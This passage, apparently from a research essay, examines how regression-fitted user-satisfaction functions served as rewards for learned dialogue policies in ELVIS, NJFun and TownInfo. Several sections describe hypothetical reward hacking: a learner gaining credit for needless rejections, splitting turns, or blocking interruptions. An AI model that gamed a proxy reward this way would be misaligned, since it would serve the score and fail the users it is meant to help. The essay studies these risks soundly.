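Both gains are measured in standard deviations over the log. χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions is from the logged mix. It is 0 if the two are identical and large if the new policy often does what the log rarely shows. The inequality holds whether or not the predictors cause satisfaction, because it concerns only how often things happen.

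The bound separates the good change from the bad one among the three ways of handling a call. Always using way 1, which already made up half the log, gives a χ² of about 1. The reward rises by 0.97 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.55; it actually rises by 1.0. Always using way 3 raises the reward more, by 1.25 standard deviations, but χ² is 49 and the bound allows quality to fall by as much as 2.4; it actually falls by 2.2.

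The bound is hard to meet at the correlations that satisfaction functions reach. Walker's 39% of variance explained corresponds to an r of about 0.62. Suppose a coin flip chose between two strategies in the logged dialogues, and the new policy always uses the better-scoring one, which gives a χ² of 1. The guarantee then applies only if the score rises by more than 0.78 standard deviations. Since this policy gains half the gap between the two strategies, their scores would have to differ by more than 1.56 standard deviations, and two equally frequent groups can differ by at most 2. Part of the unexplained 61% is presumably individual whim, which no policy can exploit, so the true requirement is lower. Still, a function that fits this loosely gives little assurance even for a choice between two familiar strategies, and anyone relying on it is assuming that the weights are roughly causal.

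*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this bound, under which a policy should stay closer to the reference policy when the correlation is weaker. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies much more powerful optimisers. It proves that, for any amount of information about the true reward, there is an imperfect proxy that improves on present performance if its optimiser is constrained enough. Without constraints, a capable enough optimiser of such a proxy does great damage.

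Some evidence from dialogue systems also suggests that a fitted function can match users' judgements of small changes. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* compared versions of a train-information system called TOOT, one of which let callers change how the system conducted the dialogue. Callers rated the adaptable version differently from the fixed one, and a PARADISE function that explained 55% of the variance in ratings helped to account for the difference. This evidence is limited because the researchers had fitted the function to ratings of the same versions. A fair test would be to train a policy on the score and then ask new callers to rate it.

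## What happened when an email system was trained on the score?

Walker tested this on ELVIS. In the training phase, 73 people each made three phone calls to a version that chose some of its strategies at random, giving 219 rated dialogues. Walker fitted a performance function to these calls and used it as the reward for a learning algorithm. Six new people then called a version of ELVIS that used a policy based on what the algorithm had learned.

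On each call, the caller had two things to do in a small test inbox. A typical caller had to find a message from Kim and note the time and place of a meeting, then find Lee's phone number in another message. Afterwards the caller used a web form to enter this information, answer yes or no on whether the task was complete, and fill in the satisfaction survey.

### What ELVIS could choose

Walker left three kinds of choice open. ELVIS could lead the conversation or let the caller lead. In the paper's examples, a caller under system initiative says "Read", "Sender", "Kim" and "Next" before hearing about the meeting, while a caller under mixed initiative says "Read me my messages from Kim" and then "Next message". When several messages matched a request, ELVIS could list them and start reading the first (Read-First), list them and stop (Read-Summary-Only), or list them and tell the caller what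 to say next (Read-Choice-Prompt). When a caller asked for a summary of the inbox, ELVIS could give both sender and subject (Summarize-Both), pick whichever was informative at that point (Summarize-System), or ask the caller which to use (Summarize-Choice-Prompt). Everything else, including help messages and the response to silence, followed fixed rules.

ELVIS tracks 13 variables during a call, which allow 110,592 combinations. Two hundred calls are too few to learn from that many states, so Walker gave the learning algorithm only four variables: whether ELVIS knows the caller's name, which initiative strategy it is using, how many of the two errands are finished, and whether the caller wants to read or summarise. This leaves 18 states. Twelve of them offer a choice of three strategies and one offers a choice of two, so there are 2 × 3¹² = 1,062,882 possible policies.

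The state description has to include the initiative strategy. If calls with different strategies led into the same later states, the algorithm would work back from the same values and could not tell the strategies apart.

Few of the million policies resemble anything in the log. ELVIS used one strategy of each kind throughout a call to avoid confusing people, so at most 18 combinations occurred. The learned policy summarised the inbox one way at first and another way later in the call, which never happened in the logged calls.

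### The equation as a reward

The regression on the training calls gave this function, with every measure converted to a z-score:

Performance = 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection%

Comp is the caller's report of whether the task was complete. MRS is the mean recognition score. BargeIn% is the rate at which the caller interrupted ELVIS, and Rejection% is the rate at which ELVIS declined to act on an utterance because it was not confident it had heard correctly. The equation explains 39% of the variance in ratings. The reported F statistic implies that 197 of the 219 calls were used in the regression.

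ELVIS could not have computed this reward on its own, because Comp comes from the web form and the researchers scored recognition by hand, comparing recordings with the system's log. Walker thought that time and turn counts were unlikely to carry over to other tasks, and the equation includes neither, so it would not directly penalize a policy that lengthened calls.

Walker used the equation to score each call and assigned the score to the call's final state. The algorithm then updated the values of earlier states from those of later ones, repeating this until the values changed by less than 5% of the range of performance scores. The resulting policy used system initiative and Read-First throughout. It used Summarize-Both until the caller had completed one task, and Summarize-System after that.

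For the initiative choice, this procedure is close to comparing the mean predicted satisfaction of system-initiative calls with that of mixed-initiative calls. In an earlier run on 108 calls, reported by Walker, Fromer and Narayanan in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, system initiative had a value of 0.249 and mixed initiative −0.174. The difference was visible after about 50 calls. The summary strategies were harder to separate, and some of their values had not settled after 124 calls.

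### Credit for failing to understand

The last term in the equation has an odd sign, because a call scores higher if ELVIS more often replied with something like "I'm sorry, I didn't understand you". Walker gives no explanation. Fromer (1998) also found a positive weight on these rejections in her MIT master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System*, which used an overlapping set of ELVIS calls. She called the result nonintuitive and suggested that it may reflect a trade-off with other terms, or that rejections may have worked like help messages.

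The positive weight on rejections could be a reasonable description of the logged calls. A regression weight describes how predicted satisfaction changes with one predictor when the others stay the same, and rejections already count against the recognition score. If two calls have the same recognition score and one has more rejections, the other probably has more misunderstandings that ELVIS acted on. A rejected caller has to repeat the request, while a misunderstood caller may have to listen to the wrong person's email and then find the way back.

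It is riskier as a reward. Suppose a stronger learner could also set the confidence threshold below which ELVIS rejects an utterance. Callers might well be happier if ELVIS rejected requests it would otherwise have got wrong. But the equation gives the same direct credit for rejecting a request ELVIS heard correctly, and such rejections lower the score only through their effects on recognition and completion. A learner could soften the effect on recognition by adding easy yes/no questions, and the equation does not penalize the extra turns.

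ELVIS could do none of this, because its threshold and rejection messages were fixed. The rejection term still had a small influence on the choice of initiative. Mixed-initiative calls had twice the rejection rate of system-initiative calls (0.08 against 0.04), which raised their score, but recognition has more than three times the weight of rejection and was much better under system initiative.

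### What the cross-validation checked

Walker tested the equation by tenfold cross-validation, each time fitting it to a random 90% of the calls and measuring the fit on the other 10%. On average, the equation explained 37% of the variance in the calls used for fitting and 38% in the held-out calls. Walker concluded that the equation would generalise to new ELVIS dialogues.

That follows for new calls from the same mixture of callers and strategies. Cross-validation guards against weights that fit chance patterns in the sample, which was a small risk with four predictors and about 200 calls. It cannot detect confounding. In the earlier invented example of clear speakers, the misleading slope of 0.7 would fit every held-out tenth of the data just as well.

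The data were also split by call, not by caller. Each person called three times, so for nearly every held-out call, the fitting set contained other calls by the same person. Someone who speaks clearly and rates generously presumably does so in all three. Holding out all of a person's calls would have been a stricter test of how the equation works for new callers, but it still would not have shown how it works for a new policy. Testing that requires comparing predicted with rated satisfaction on calls made under the new policy. Walker collected 18 such calls and recorded all four predictors, but reports only their averages.

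### Six new callers

Walker changed the learned policy slightly before testing it. The original switched summary styles based on how many errands the caller had finished, information that an experimenter has but a working email system would not. The tested version used Summarize-System throughout, because that style had the highest average value over the whole call and was only slightly below the best style at the start. Walker acknowledges that this risked testing a policy that was not optimal. The change also removed the mid-call switch, which no training call contained.

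The six callers had never used ELVIS. They carried out the same errands as the training callers, three calls each.

| Average per call | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | Training, all | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed (caller's report) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rejection% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
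| Barge-ins | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| BargeIn% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |
| Rated satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |

Rated satisfaction rose by 4.2 points on a scale from 8 to 40 (F = 4.07, p = .047). Walker does not give the degrees of freedom, but the F and p values fit a comparison of 79 callers' averages, not 237 separate calls. The test therefore probably treated each caller as one observation, which is correct because three ratings from one person are not independent.

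The BargeIn% row cannot be right as printed, because the overall training figure of 0.18 is higher than the figures for both strategies, 0.08 and 0.09. The figures probably use different denominators. Those for the two strategies match barge-ins divided by all turns, while the overall and test figures match barge-ins divided by the caller's turns alone. On either basis, the rate rose by about two thirds between training and test. The time row also looks inconsistent, because the overall mean of 312 seconds is closer to the mixed-initiative mean, while most of the other rows imply that the majority of calls were system-initiative.

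### How much of the gain does the equation explain?

Completion is the only predictor that moved clearly in the direction that raises the score. A yes/no measure with a mean of 0.85 has a standard deviation of about 0.36, so completion's rise of 0.09 is a quarter of a standard deviation. With a weight of 0.27, that adds 0.07 standard deviations to predicted satisfaction. Walker does not report the standard deviation of the ratings, but even if it were as large as 8 points, completion would account for only about half a point of the 4.2-point rise in ratings.

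The equation's other terms don't add to the gain from completion, because recognition fell slightly, the rejection rate was unchanged, and barge-ins, which lower the score, increased. If the standard deviation of BargeIn% is 0.15, which is a guess, the barge-ins would cancel that gain entirely. The equation therefore accounts for perhaps an eighth of the improvement, and possibly none.

Even the rise in completion is uncertain. The rate of 0.94 comes from 17 successes in 18 calls. If the true rate had stayed at the 85% seen in training, 17 or more successes would still occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

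The system-initiative training calls are a better comparison, because the tested policy used system initiative throughout. Completion was 0.07 higher in the test calls than in these training calls, and recognition was 0.07 lower. Recognition has twice the weight of completion, and its standard deviation is almost certainly smaller because completion is a yes/no measure. The equation therefore almost certainly gives the test calls a lower score than these training calls, although callers rated the test calls 2.8 points higher.

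Predicted and rated satisfaction therefore diverged, to the callers' benefit. This is hardly the failure that Goodhart's law would suggest, but it is poor evidence that the score is safe to maximise. Training did not noticeably raise the score among the test callers, so the experiment shows little about what happens when a policy raises it a lot.

If the gain is real, something outside the equation produced it. Read-First may have spared callers a decision, or Summarize-System may have kept the summaries short. The difference could also come from who the callers were. Walker tested the new policy on a separate group after the training phase and did not assign callers at random to the old and new versions. Many of the training callers in one part of the project were summer interns who were not native speakers of English, according to *What Can I Say?* (Walker, Fromer and colleagues, 1998).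 With only six people in the test group, one unusually generous rater could add a point to the average.

### What the ratings already showed

The 4.2-point gain is measured against a temporary baseline, a random mixture that included the unpopular mixed-initiative calls. Measured against the system-initiative calls alone, the gain is about a third smaller, at 2.8 points. The F and p values imply that callers' averages had a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. With that spread and about 50 system-initiative callers, a 2.8-point gain gives a t statistic of about 1.3, well short of significance.

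The training callers' ratings favored system initiative even without a fitted equation, averaging 28.9 against 25.0 for mixed initiative. An earlier comparison by Walker and colleagues, in which 36 interns each used one version for three calls, found the same preference, 26.6 against 23.7 (p = .02), even though mixed initiative was more efficient, with 17.6 user turns per call against 25.9.

The ratings also agree with the choice of reading and summary strategies. Fromer gives average ratings for the three versions of ELVIS in the experiment that varied them:

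| Reading strategy | Summary strategy | Rated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Read-First | Summarize-System | 28.9 |
| Read-Choice-Prompt | Summarize-Both | 28.4 |
| Read-Summary-Only | Summarize-Choice-Prompt | 27.3 |

The best-rated version used the same strategies as the tested policy. The differences in ratings are small and may be noise. The table also suggests that the experimenters always paired the strategies this way. If they did, we cannot tell from the ratings whether callers preferred the way ELVIS read messages or the way it summarised them, and a learning algorithm using the same calls would have the same difficulty.

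Walker acknowledges that the space of policies was small enough that researchers could conceivably have compared the strategies with ordinary hypothesis tests, and that the main aim was to find out whether the method could work. Walker also points out that the choice of reward matters. Callers could finish the errands with any version of ELVIS, so a learner rewarded only for task completion would have found no difference between the strategies.

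### Other rewards, other policies

The ELVIS researchers fitted several functions to overlapping sets of calls, and the functions differ:

| Source | Calls collected | Function | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | 108 | 0.47 recognition + 0.21 completion − 0.15 time | 38% |
| Fromer | 232 | 0.54 recognition + 0.25 completion − 0.34 time + 0.26 system turns + 0.20 rejections − 0.10 barge-ins | 37% |
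| Walker | 219 | 0.54 recognition + 0.27 completion + 0.15 Rejection% − 0.09 BargeIn% | 39% |

All three functions fit about equally well. The weights on recognition and completion are similar across all three, but the weights on the other terms vary much more. The function in the thesis penalises time and rewards system turns. These two measures must be closely related, so their weights may partly offset each other. This hardly matters for predicting ratings, because long calls usually have many turns. But a learner could raise its score by breaking its messages into many short turns within the same time.

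Fromer also tried giving ELVIS a reward in every state and not only at the end of the call. She fitted another function using measures that she could compute state by state:

Performance(S) = 0.55 recognition − 0.09 system turns + 0.23 rejections + 0.25 completion

The reward for a state was the average of this value over every time ELVIS had been in it. The function explained 35% of the variance in ratings of whole calls. Nobody had rated individual moments, so applying the function to single states again assumes that weights from whole calls hold for parts of calls.

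Adding these state rewards left system initiative as the best choice but changed the preferred summary from Summarize-System to Summarize-Both at every stage of the task. The best reading strategy had been Read-Summary-Only at every stage. With the state rewards, it was Read-First at the start and Read-Choice-Prompt once the caller had finished an errand. The values of the reading strategies had differed by at most 0.18 and now differed by up to 1.5, so the ranking depended largely on the state rewards.

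Fromer considered the results with state rewards more reliable because more of the values had converged. Convergence shows that the algorithm has found the values a reward implies, which it would also do for a bad reward. Only ratings from callers who had used both policies, or from two comparable groups that had each used one, could show which policy people prefer.

The weight on rejections may have contributed to the change. When callers were choosing among several messages, ELVIS rejected their utterances three times as often under Read-First and Read-Choice-Prompt as under Read-Summary-Only. Those two strategies moved ahead once each state had a reward that gave rejections a positive weight. A learner exploiting the weight would shift in this direction, but the thesis does not break the values down by term, and recognition or completion may explain the change. The versions with these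 two strategies had higher average ratings, so the change does not appear to have made callers less satisfied.

Fromer wanted ELVIS to learn during live use, which requires a reward that the system can compute itself. She proposed replacing the hand-scored recognition measure with the recogniser's confidence, which correlates strongly with it. She also proposed that ELVIS count an errand as finished whenever it read out a message, since the caller had either found something useful or ruled the message out. That may be a fair estimate when callers choose what to hear, but under Read-First, ELVIS starts reading without being asked. If the same estimate were used for the completion term in the reward, ELVIS would be rewarded for reading out a message that nobody had chosen.

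### Callers with more practice

Walker warns that the performance function might change over time. The training callers were novices who used ELVIS three times, whereas people who check their email by phone would call repeatedly and might come to prefer other strategies. The test inboxes were also very small, and the best strategies could differ for a folder with hundreds of messages.

The project's own data show how quickly callers change. Among the 36 interns studied by Walker and colleagues, the recognition score under mixed initiative rose from 0.68 on the first call to 0.76 on the third, and the average call shortened from 333 to 233 seconds. System-initiative calls stayed at around 320 seconds. The researchers had predicted that callers would prefer mixed initiative by the third call, but its average rating on that call was 24.4, still below the 27.2 that system initiative received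 on the first. *What Can I Say?* interprets this as evidence that callers care more about the quality of the interaction than about efficiency. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, an earlier trial with 12 callers, had found no significant difference in overall satisfaction between the two strategies. Three calls may be too few for callers to come to prefer mixed initiative, and no ELVIS experiment followed them for longer.

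Interruptions are the clearest case of a predictor whose meaning could change with practice. In the 36-person study, callers using the system-initiative version interrupted ELVIS 3.6 times on the first call and 7.3 times on the third, which the researchers took as a sign that callers were learning what to say and growing more confident. But the performance function gives interruptions a negative weight, so callers who know the system well enough to cut it short lower its score. A system trained on this score would gain on this term by switching off interruptions, if it could. Walker, however, thinks Read-First is little burden to callers precisely because they can interrupt a message they don't want to hear.

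## Does satisfaction rise when training improves task completion?

ELVIS callers gave higher ratings to a policy that had barely improved the measures in its performance function. Experiments with two other systems, NJFun and TownInfo, had the opposite result. Their learned policies completed more tasks than the versions the researchers compared them with, but users' ratings hardly changed, even though PARADISE treats task success as one cause of satisfaction.

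### A reward for finishing the task

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, trained NJFun, a telephone system that helps people find things to do in New Jersey. NJFun tries to get the type of activity, the town and the time of day from the caller, then searches a database. In 42 states of the conversation, it can choose between two actions. Some choices are about how open-ended a question to ask, and the others are about whether to confirm what NJFun heard. This gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, compared with about a million for ELVIS. The designers wrote every prompt so that any sequence of choices would make sense to a caller.

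The reward was +1 if NJFun searched the database with exactly the three values in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers knew which task each caller was attempting, so they could compute the reward from the system's logs without using anyone's opinion of the call. Singh and colleagues list a learned reward function, of the kind Walker used for ELVIS, as future work.

In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version that chose at random wherever it had a choice. The researchers used these calls to estimate how callers responded to each action in each state, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. The resulting system opens with "How may I help you?", asks a narrower question if that fails, and confirms mainly when the speech recogniser has low confidence. Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to this system, using the same six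 tasks.

NJFun's task completion rose from 52% to 64% (p = .059). A version that gives partial credit rose from 1.72 to 2.18 on a scale from −1 to 3 (p = .029). A recognition measure, which gives one point for each correct value and half a point for each value left open, rose from 2.48 to 2.67 out of 3 (p = .038). These gains are not really separate, because all three measures describe the same database search. The recognition measure is also a weak indicator of how well NJFun recognized speech, since a system can raise it by asking again.

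The gain was less than half of what the researchers' model had predicted. Its expected reward for the learned policy was 0.534, which corresponds to completing 77% of calls, but the actual average was 0.274. Some of the shortfall may come from differences between the two groups of callers, and some from searching through many policies, which tends to favour those with inflated estimates. Singh and colleagues checked the model on 1,000 randomly generated policies, and its predictions agreed well, on average, with the results of training calls that happened to follow each policy. But that check used the same calls as the model, and the random policies had not been selected for their high predicted rewards. Rewarding the outcome itself avoids the problem of a bad proxy, but the model can still overestimate how well the chosen policy will do.

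### Early calls and later calls

The average doesn't show a difference between callers' first two tasks and their last four. Singh and colleagues label these "novice" and "expert" calls, although the same people made both. They split the calls there because earlier work had found that new users perform about as well as experienced ones after two tasks.

| Calls | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
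| Tasks 1 and 2 ("novices") | 66% | 55% | < .3 |
| Tasks 3 to 6 ("experts") | 46% | 69% | < .001 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy became slightly specialised for experienced callers, since most of the training calls came from people who had already made at least two. That is plausible, but the learned policy may instead be better at hard tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, starting with a museum in Morristown and an evening cruise from Cape May. With the random version, callers completed 66% of these first two tasks and only 46% of the rest. Practice seldom makes people worse, so the later tasks were probably harder.

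If the specialisation is real, it matters more outside the laboratory. These callers had agreed to attempt six tasks, so a bad first call did not make them give up. Members of the public may stop calling if their first two calls fail, and a reward averaged over everyone's calls gives no extra weight to those early ones.

The split is also a better test than the overall averages of whether satisfaction follows completion. If it does, ratings should have fallen slightly on the first two tasks and risen on the last four, but Singh and colleagues report the split only for completion.

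### What callers thought of NJFun

In a web survey after each call, callers rated the conversation as good, so-so or bad (scored 1, 0 and −1) and rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5. The first four columns below come from the published results, and the last two are estimates worked back from them.

| Answer | Training | Test | p | 95% interval for the change | Rise needed for an 80% chance of significance |
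|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall feedback (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | .42 | −0.24 to +0.10 | 0.25 |
| Easy to find the place | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 | – | – |
| Knew what to say | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 | −0.44 to +0.30 | 0.53 |
| NJFun understood me | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 | −0.26 to +0.46 | 0.51 |
| Would use it regularly | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 | −0.65 to +0.35 | 0.71 |

None of the changes is significant. The sum of the four agreement scores, the closest equivalent to PARADISE's satisfaction total, is 13.38 for training and 13.27 for the test, on a scale from 4 to 20. The survey also asked callers whether they had completed the task and got the information they needed. Singh and colleagues do not report those answers, which would have shown whether callers noticed the improvement. Callers may not have noticed it, because a search that leaves the town open counts as a failure under the reward, but the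 caller still hears the right museum somewhere in a longer list.

The ratings did change in one respect, which Singh and colleagues call a "move to the middle". Fewer callers gave extremely good or extremely bad answers about the learned policy, and this held to some degree on all five questions. If ratings simply followed completion, the increase in completed calls should have moved answers from the bottom of the scale to the top. Singh and colleagues have no firm explanation. A random mixture of strategies may produce more very good and very bad calls than a fixed policy does. The same 75 people answered all five questions, so the consistency across them is weaker evidence than it looks.

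### How large a rise could NJFun have missed?

A difference and its p-value give the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Willingness to use NJFun regularly fell by 0.15 (p = .55). With 75 callers, that p-value corresponds to a t statistic of 0.60, so the standard error is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed change, and a true rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. These estimates assume that Singh and colleagues compared callers' averages when testing the ratings, as they did for completion. The change in ease of use is too small, after rounding, for the calculation to work.

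Completion went up by about 11 percentage points. If callers who complete a task rate the call higher by some gap, the extra completions should raise the average rating by about 0.11 times that gap. Even a gap of 2 points on a five-point scale, which would be very large, would raise the average by only 0.23. The experiment had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a rise of that size in willingness to use NJFun again. If every successful caller had answered 5 and every unsuccessful one 1, the rise would have been 0.45, and the test would still have missed it more often than not.

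Recognition improved too, so a prediction based on completion alone may understate the expected rise in satisfaction. ELVIS's weights on recognition (0.54) and completion (0.27) predict a rise of at most about 0.35 standard deviations for NJFun. That is at most about 0.4 points if the answers for single calls have a standard deviation of 1.2, which is a guess. This is below the rise that any of the five-point questions needed. The estimate is rough because the two systems measured recognition differently and nobody had fitted a satisfaction function to NJFun.

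The overall feedback is more informative. The upper end of its interval is +0.10, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about 0.9 between successful and unsuccessful callers, nearly the whole step from "so-so" to "good". This is evidence against a very strong effect of completion, unless the learned policy also did something that callers disliked. A moderate effect is entirely possible.

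### TownInfo

Lemon, Georgila and Henderson ran a better-controlled comparison in 2006, described in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*. They tested TownInfo, a system that helps people find hotels, bars and restaurants in a town and replies in speech and on a map. They compared a learned policy with one written by hand, whereas the NJFun trial had compared its learned policy with one that chose at random. Eighteen people each did ten tasks, five with each policy, and half of them started with the learned one. The recogniser, voice, map and database were the same throughout.

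After each of the 180 dialogues, users wrote down the place the system had offered and said whether it matched what they were looking for. They also rated three statements from 1 to 5: that it was easy to get the information, that the system worked as they expected, and that they would like to use it regularly.

| Average | Hand-written policy | Learned policy | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived completion | 67.6% | 81.8% | p < .03 |
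| System turns | 14.9 | 11.6 | p < .01 |
| User preference (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 | not significant |
| Reward | 60.5 | 74.9 | p < .03 |

A function that rewards completion and penalises length would predict clearly higher satisfaction with the learned policy. Its users were very slightly less satisfied.

Lemon and colleagues examined the dialogues to see why the learned policy completed more tasks. The hand-written policy had to fill every slot (a piece of information such as the price range), and it kept asking again about any it had trouble recognising. The learned policy sometimes skipped a slot. Skipping worked well because the database contained only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so a search with a missing value still returned a short list. They acknowledge that skipping would be more of a problem with a much larger database. Some of the gain in completion therefore comes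 from the small database, and skipped questions might well annoy people who had a definite price in mind.

Lemon and colleagues do not report the spread of the preference scores, so estimating what the trial could detect requires an assumption. Suppose the difference between one person's average ratings of the two policies has a standard deviation of 0.7, about the spread of callers' averages on two of the NJFun questions. The 95% interval for the change is then roughly −0.43 to +0.27, and the true rise would have to be about 0.5 for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant one. If users rated successful dialogues 2 points higher than unsuccessful ones, the 14-percentage-point gain in completion would raise ratings by only 0.28. Eighteen people are therefore too few to settle the question, even with each person rating both policies.

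### What was the TownInfo policy trained to do?

The reward in the table is 100 points for perceived completion minus one point per system turn, and does not include ratings. The published averages do not quite fit this formula, which gives 52.7 for the hand-written policy and 70.2 for the learned one. Perhaps the averages cover slightly different sets of dialogues.

Lemon and colleagues used this reward only to score the trial. The policy itself came from earlier work on booking flights, and they adapted it by matching up the slots, so that a rule about the destination city became a rule about the type of food. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, had trained the flight-booking policy on 697 dialogues from Communicator, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Their reward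 did include ratings:

| Part of the reward | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Actual completion | 100 |
| Perceived completion | 100 |
| Task was easy | 36 |
| System was easy to understand | 28 |
| System behaved as expected | 32 |
| Would use it in future | 36 |

Each state of the dialogue before the last cost one point. Users' own survey answers could thus supply 132 of the 332 points available.

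Henderson and colleagues took the relative weights of the four survey answers from Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues' *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems*, which compared nine travel systems that volunteers tried in June 2000. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) say in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, a later journal version of the work, that the analysis behind these weights used PARADISE. But PARADISE normally gives weights to predictors of satisfaction, and here the weights apply to the survey answers. Henderson and colleagues appear to have chosen the 100 points for each kind of completion themselves, so no regression determined how the reward weighed completion against satisfaction.

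It is also unclear how much this reward shaped the policy. Henderson and colleagues combined a model that estimated the future reward of each action with one that imitated what the logged systems usually did, and a setting controlled the influence of each. In the 2005 experiments, which used simulated users, the best policy was pure imitation, and adding any influence from the reward lowered its score. The TownInfo paper cites the result for that policy, which scored 37% higher than the best Communicator system. If the researchers moved this policy to TownInfo, no reward had shaped it, and the trial compared a blend of existing systems with a hand-written one. According to the 2008 article, however, they used a hybrid policy. With better data, the best hybrid beat imitation by 1.4% in simulation and differed from it on about a quarter of decisions. Either way, the TownInfo trial provides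 little evidence about what happens when a policy is strongly optimized for a reward.

A policy that relied on the estimated reward alone scored 34.9 in the 2008 simulations, against 138.3 for imitation, and produced no coherent sequence of actions. It often took actions that belong at the end of a conversation, even at the beginning. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the logged systems took those actions only in dialogues that were already going well. If so, earlier success raised the estimated reward for those actions, the same kind of confounding as in the example of clear speakers.

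### Why did the ratings stay flat?

The two results do not establish that Goodhart's law was at work, with the link between completion and satisfaction breaking once a policy was trained to improve completion. Showing that would also require evidence that ratings followed completion under the old policy and followed it less closely under the new one. Neither team reports these relationships, although both had the data. Either team could have tested Prentice's fourth condition by regressing ratings on completion and policy across both sets of calls.

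The NJFun reward is also less likely to stop tracking satisfaction, because the system earned it only by searching for exactly what the caller wanted. Perceived completion in TownInfo is easier to inflate because users decided for themselves whether an offer matched, though they had to judge a named hotel or bar against a written task.

Small samples explain the lack of significance quite well but the direction of the changes less well, because four of the six averages that the two teams report fell. If satisfaction had really risen by 0.2 on a five-point scale, most of the averages should have gone up. However, the five NJFun answers are not independent, and chance could easily produce this pattern.

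The remaining possibility is that satisfaction depends largely on things that completion does not capture, and that the learned policies may have made some of them worse. Confirmation is a good candidate. Singh and colleagues note that some people like systems that confirm often, even unnecessarily, because it reassures them that the system is following. The learned TownInfo policy confirmed less often than the hand-written one, which saved turns but may have left users less reassured. These two effects could cancel out in the ratings. Nobody has tested this explanation.

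Other data from Communicator show that the effect of the same failing on users' ratings can vary. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) found that satisfaction correlated less closely with speech recognition errors in 2001 than in 2000. They also found that an increase in errors reduced task completion only about half as much in 2001, which they attributed to better strategies for working around the errors.

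### Later trials

Completion and satisfaction have also risen together. *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes a system that learned to choose words to suit how much each user knew about the subject. Compared with a hand-written policy that also adapted to users, the learned policy raised task completion by 15.1% and cut the time taken by 12.6%, and users rated it significantly higher. Training on other goals can therefore raise satisfaction. But people presumably like a system that uses words they know, whether or not it helps them finish the task, so the higher ratings could come from the wording, the extra completions, or both.

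Distinguishing a small rise in satisfaction from chance would take a much larger trial than NJFun or TownInfo. If callers' averages varied as much as they did in NJFun and each policy had its own group, a trial would need roughly 190 to 370 callers per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 on a five-point question. *Adaptive Information Presentation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* reports the largest trial of this kind among those discussed here, with 131 users and more than 800 dialogues. In that trial, a learned way of presenting search results raised task completion by up to 9.7 percentage points. A trial that split 131 users into two equal groups would usually detect a rise in satisfaction only if it were at least 0.35 to 0.5 points. If completing the task made users 2 points happier, a gain of 9.7 percentage points would raise the average by only about 0.2.

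## Do the fitted weights hold for other systems and other users?

Henderson and colleagues took some of the weights in their flight-booking reward from an analysis of other people's systems. Reusing weights lets a designer train a new system without surveying callers, which is the expensive part of PARADISE. But the weights then have to describe what people want from dialogue systems in general, and they may only describe what one group of callers thought of one system.

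The AT&T researchers believed they were close to a general function. In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) fitted functions to calls with three systems and concluded that they "generalize well". In *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) used linear functions and decision trees on two systems. They fitted each model to some of the dialogues and tested it on others to see how well it generalized across systems, experimental conditions and groups of users. They called the result a first approximation to a general model. In seminar notes on the three-system paper, Bruninghaus, Soller and Bell and other readers report that its ELVIS model explained 55% of the variance. Other functions fitted to ELVIS calls explained 37% to 39%, so the fit varied considerably even for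 one system.

A satisfaction function can generalise in three senses. The same predictors may matter across systems and users, their weights may also be the same, or the function may predict how an individual new caller will rate a call. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. When the function is used as a reward, the weights matter most, because the learning system uses them to decide how much of one thing to give up for another.

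### Which predictors matter

Speech recognition performance is the predictor most likely to matter across systems and users. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite four studies from 1998 to 2002 in which the mean recognition score was the outstanding predictor. Each study has Walker, Litman or Kamm among its authors, so the four are not fully independent. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also cite a 1999 AT&T study in which the significance of the other predictors could change as the recogniser improved.

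In their own two weather-service experiments, a hidden person did the speech understanding to keep recognition errors out of the picture. In the first experiment this person also decided what the system would say, and in the second a program decided. Users in both had one fixed question to ask, one open situation such as planning a trip, and time for questions of their own. The regressions for the full survey total gave:

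Satisfaction, human manager = −0.69 N(no-data replies) − 0.16 N(steering replies)

Satisfaction, program = −0.30 N(checking ratio) − 0.23 N(time per request) + 0.18 N(κ)

For the shorter total of four questions, which Hajdinjak and Mihelič chose to reflect the dialogue manager's work, the regressions gave:

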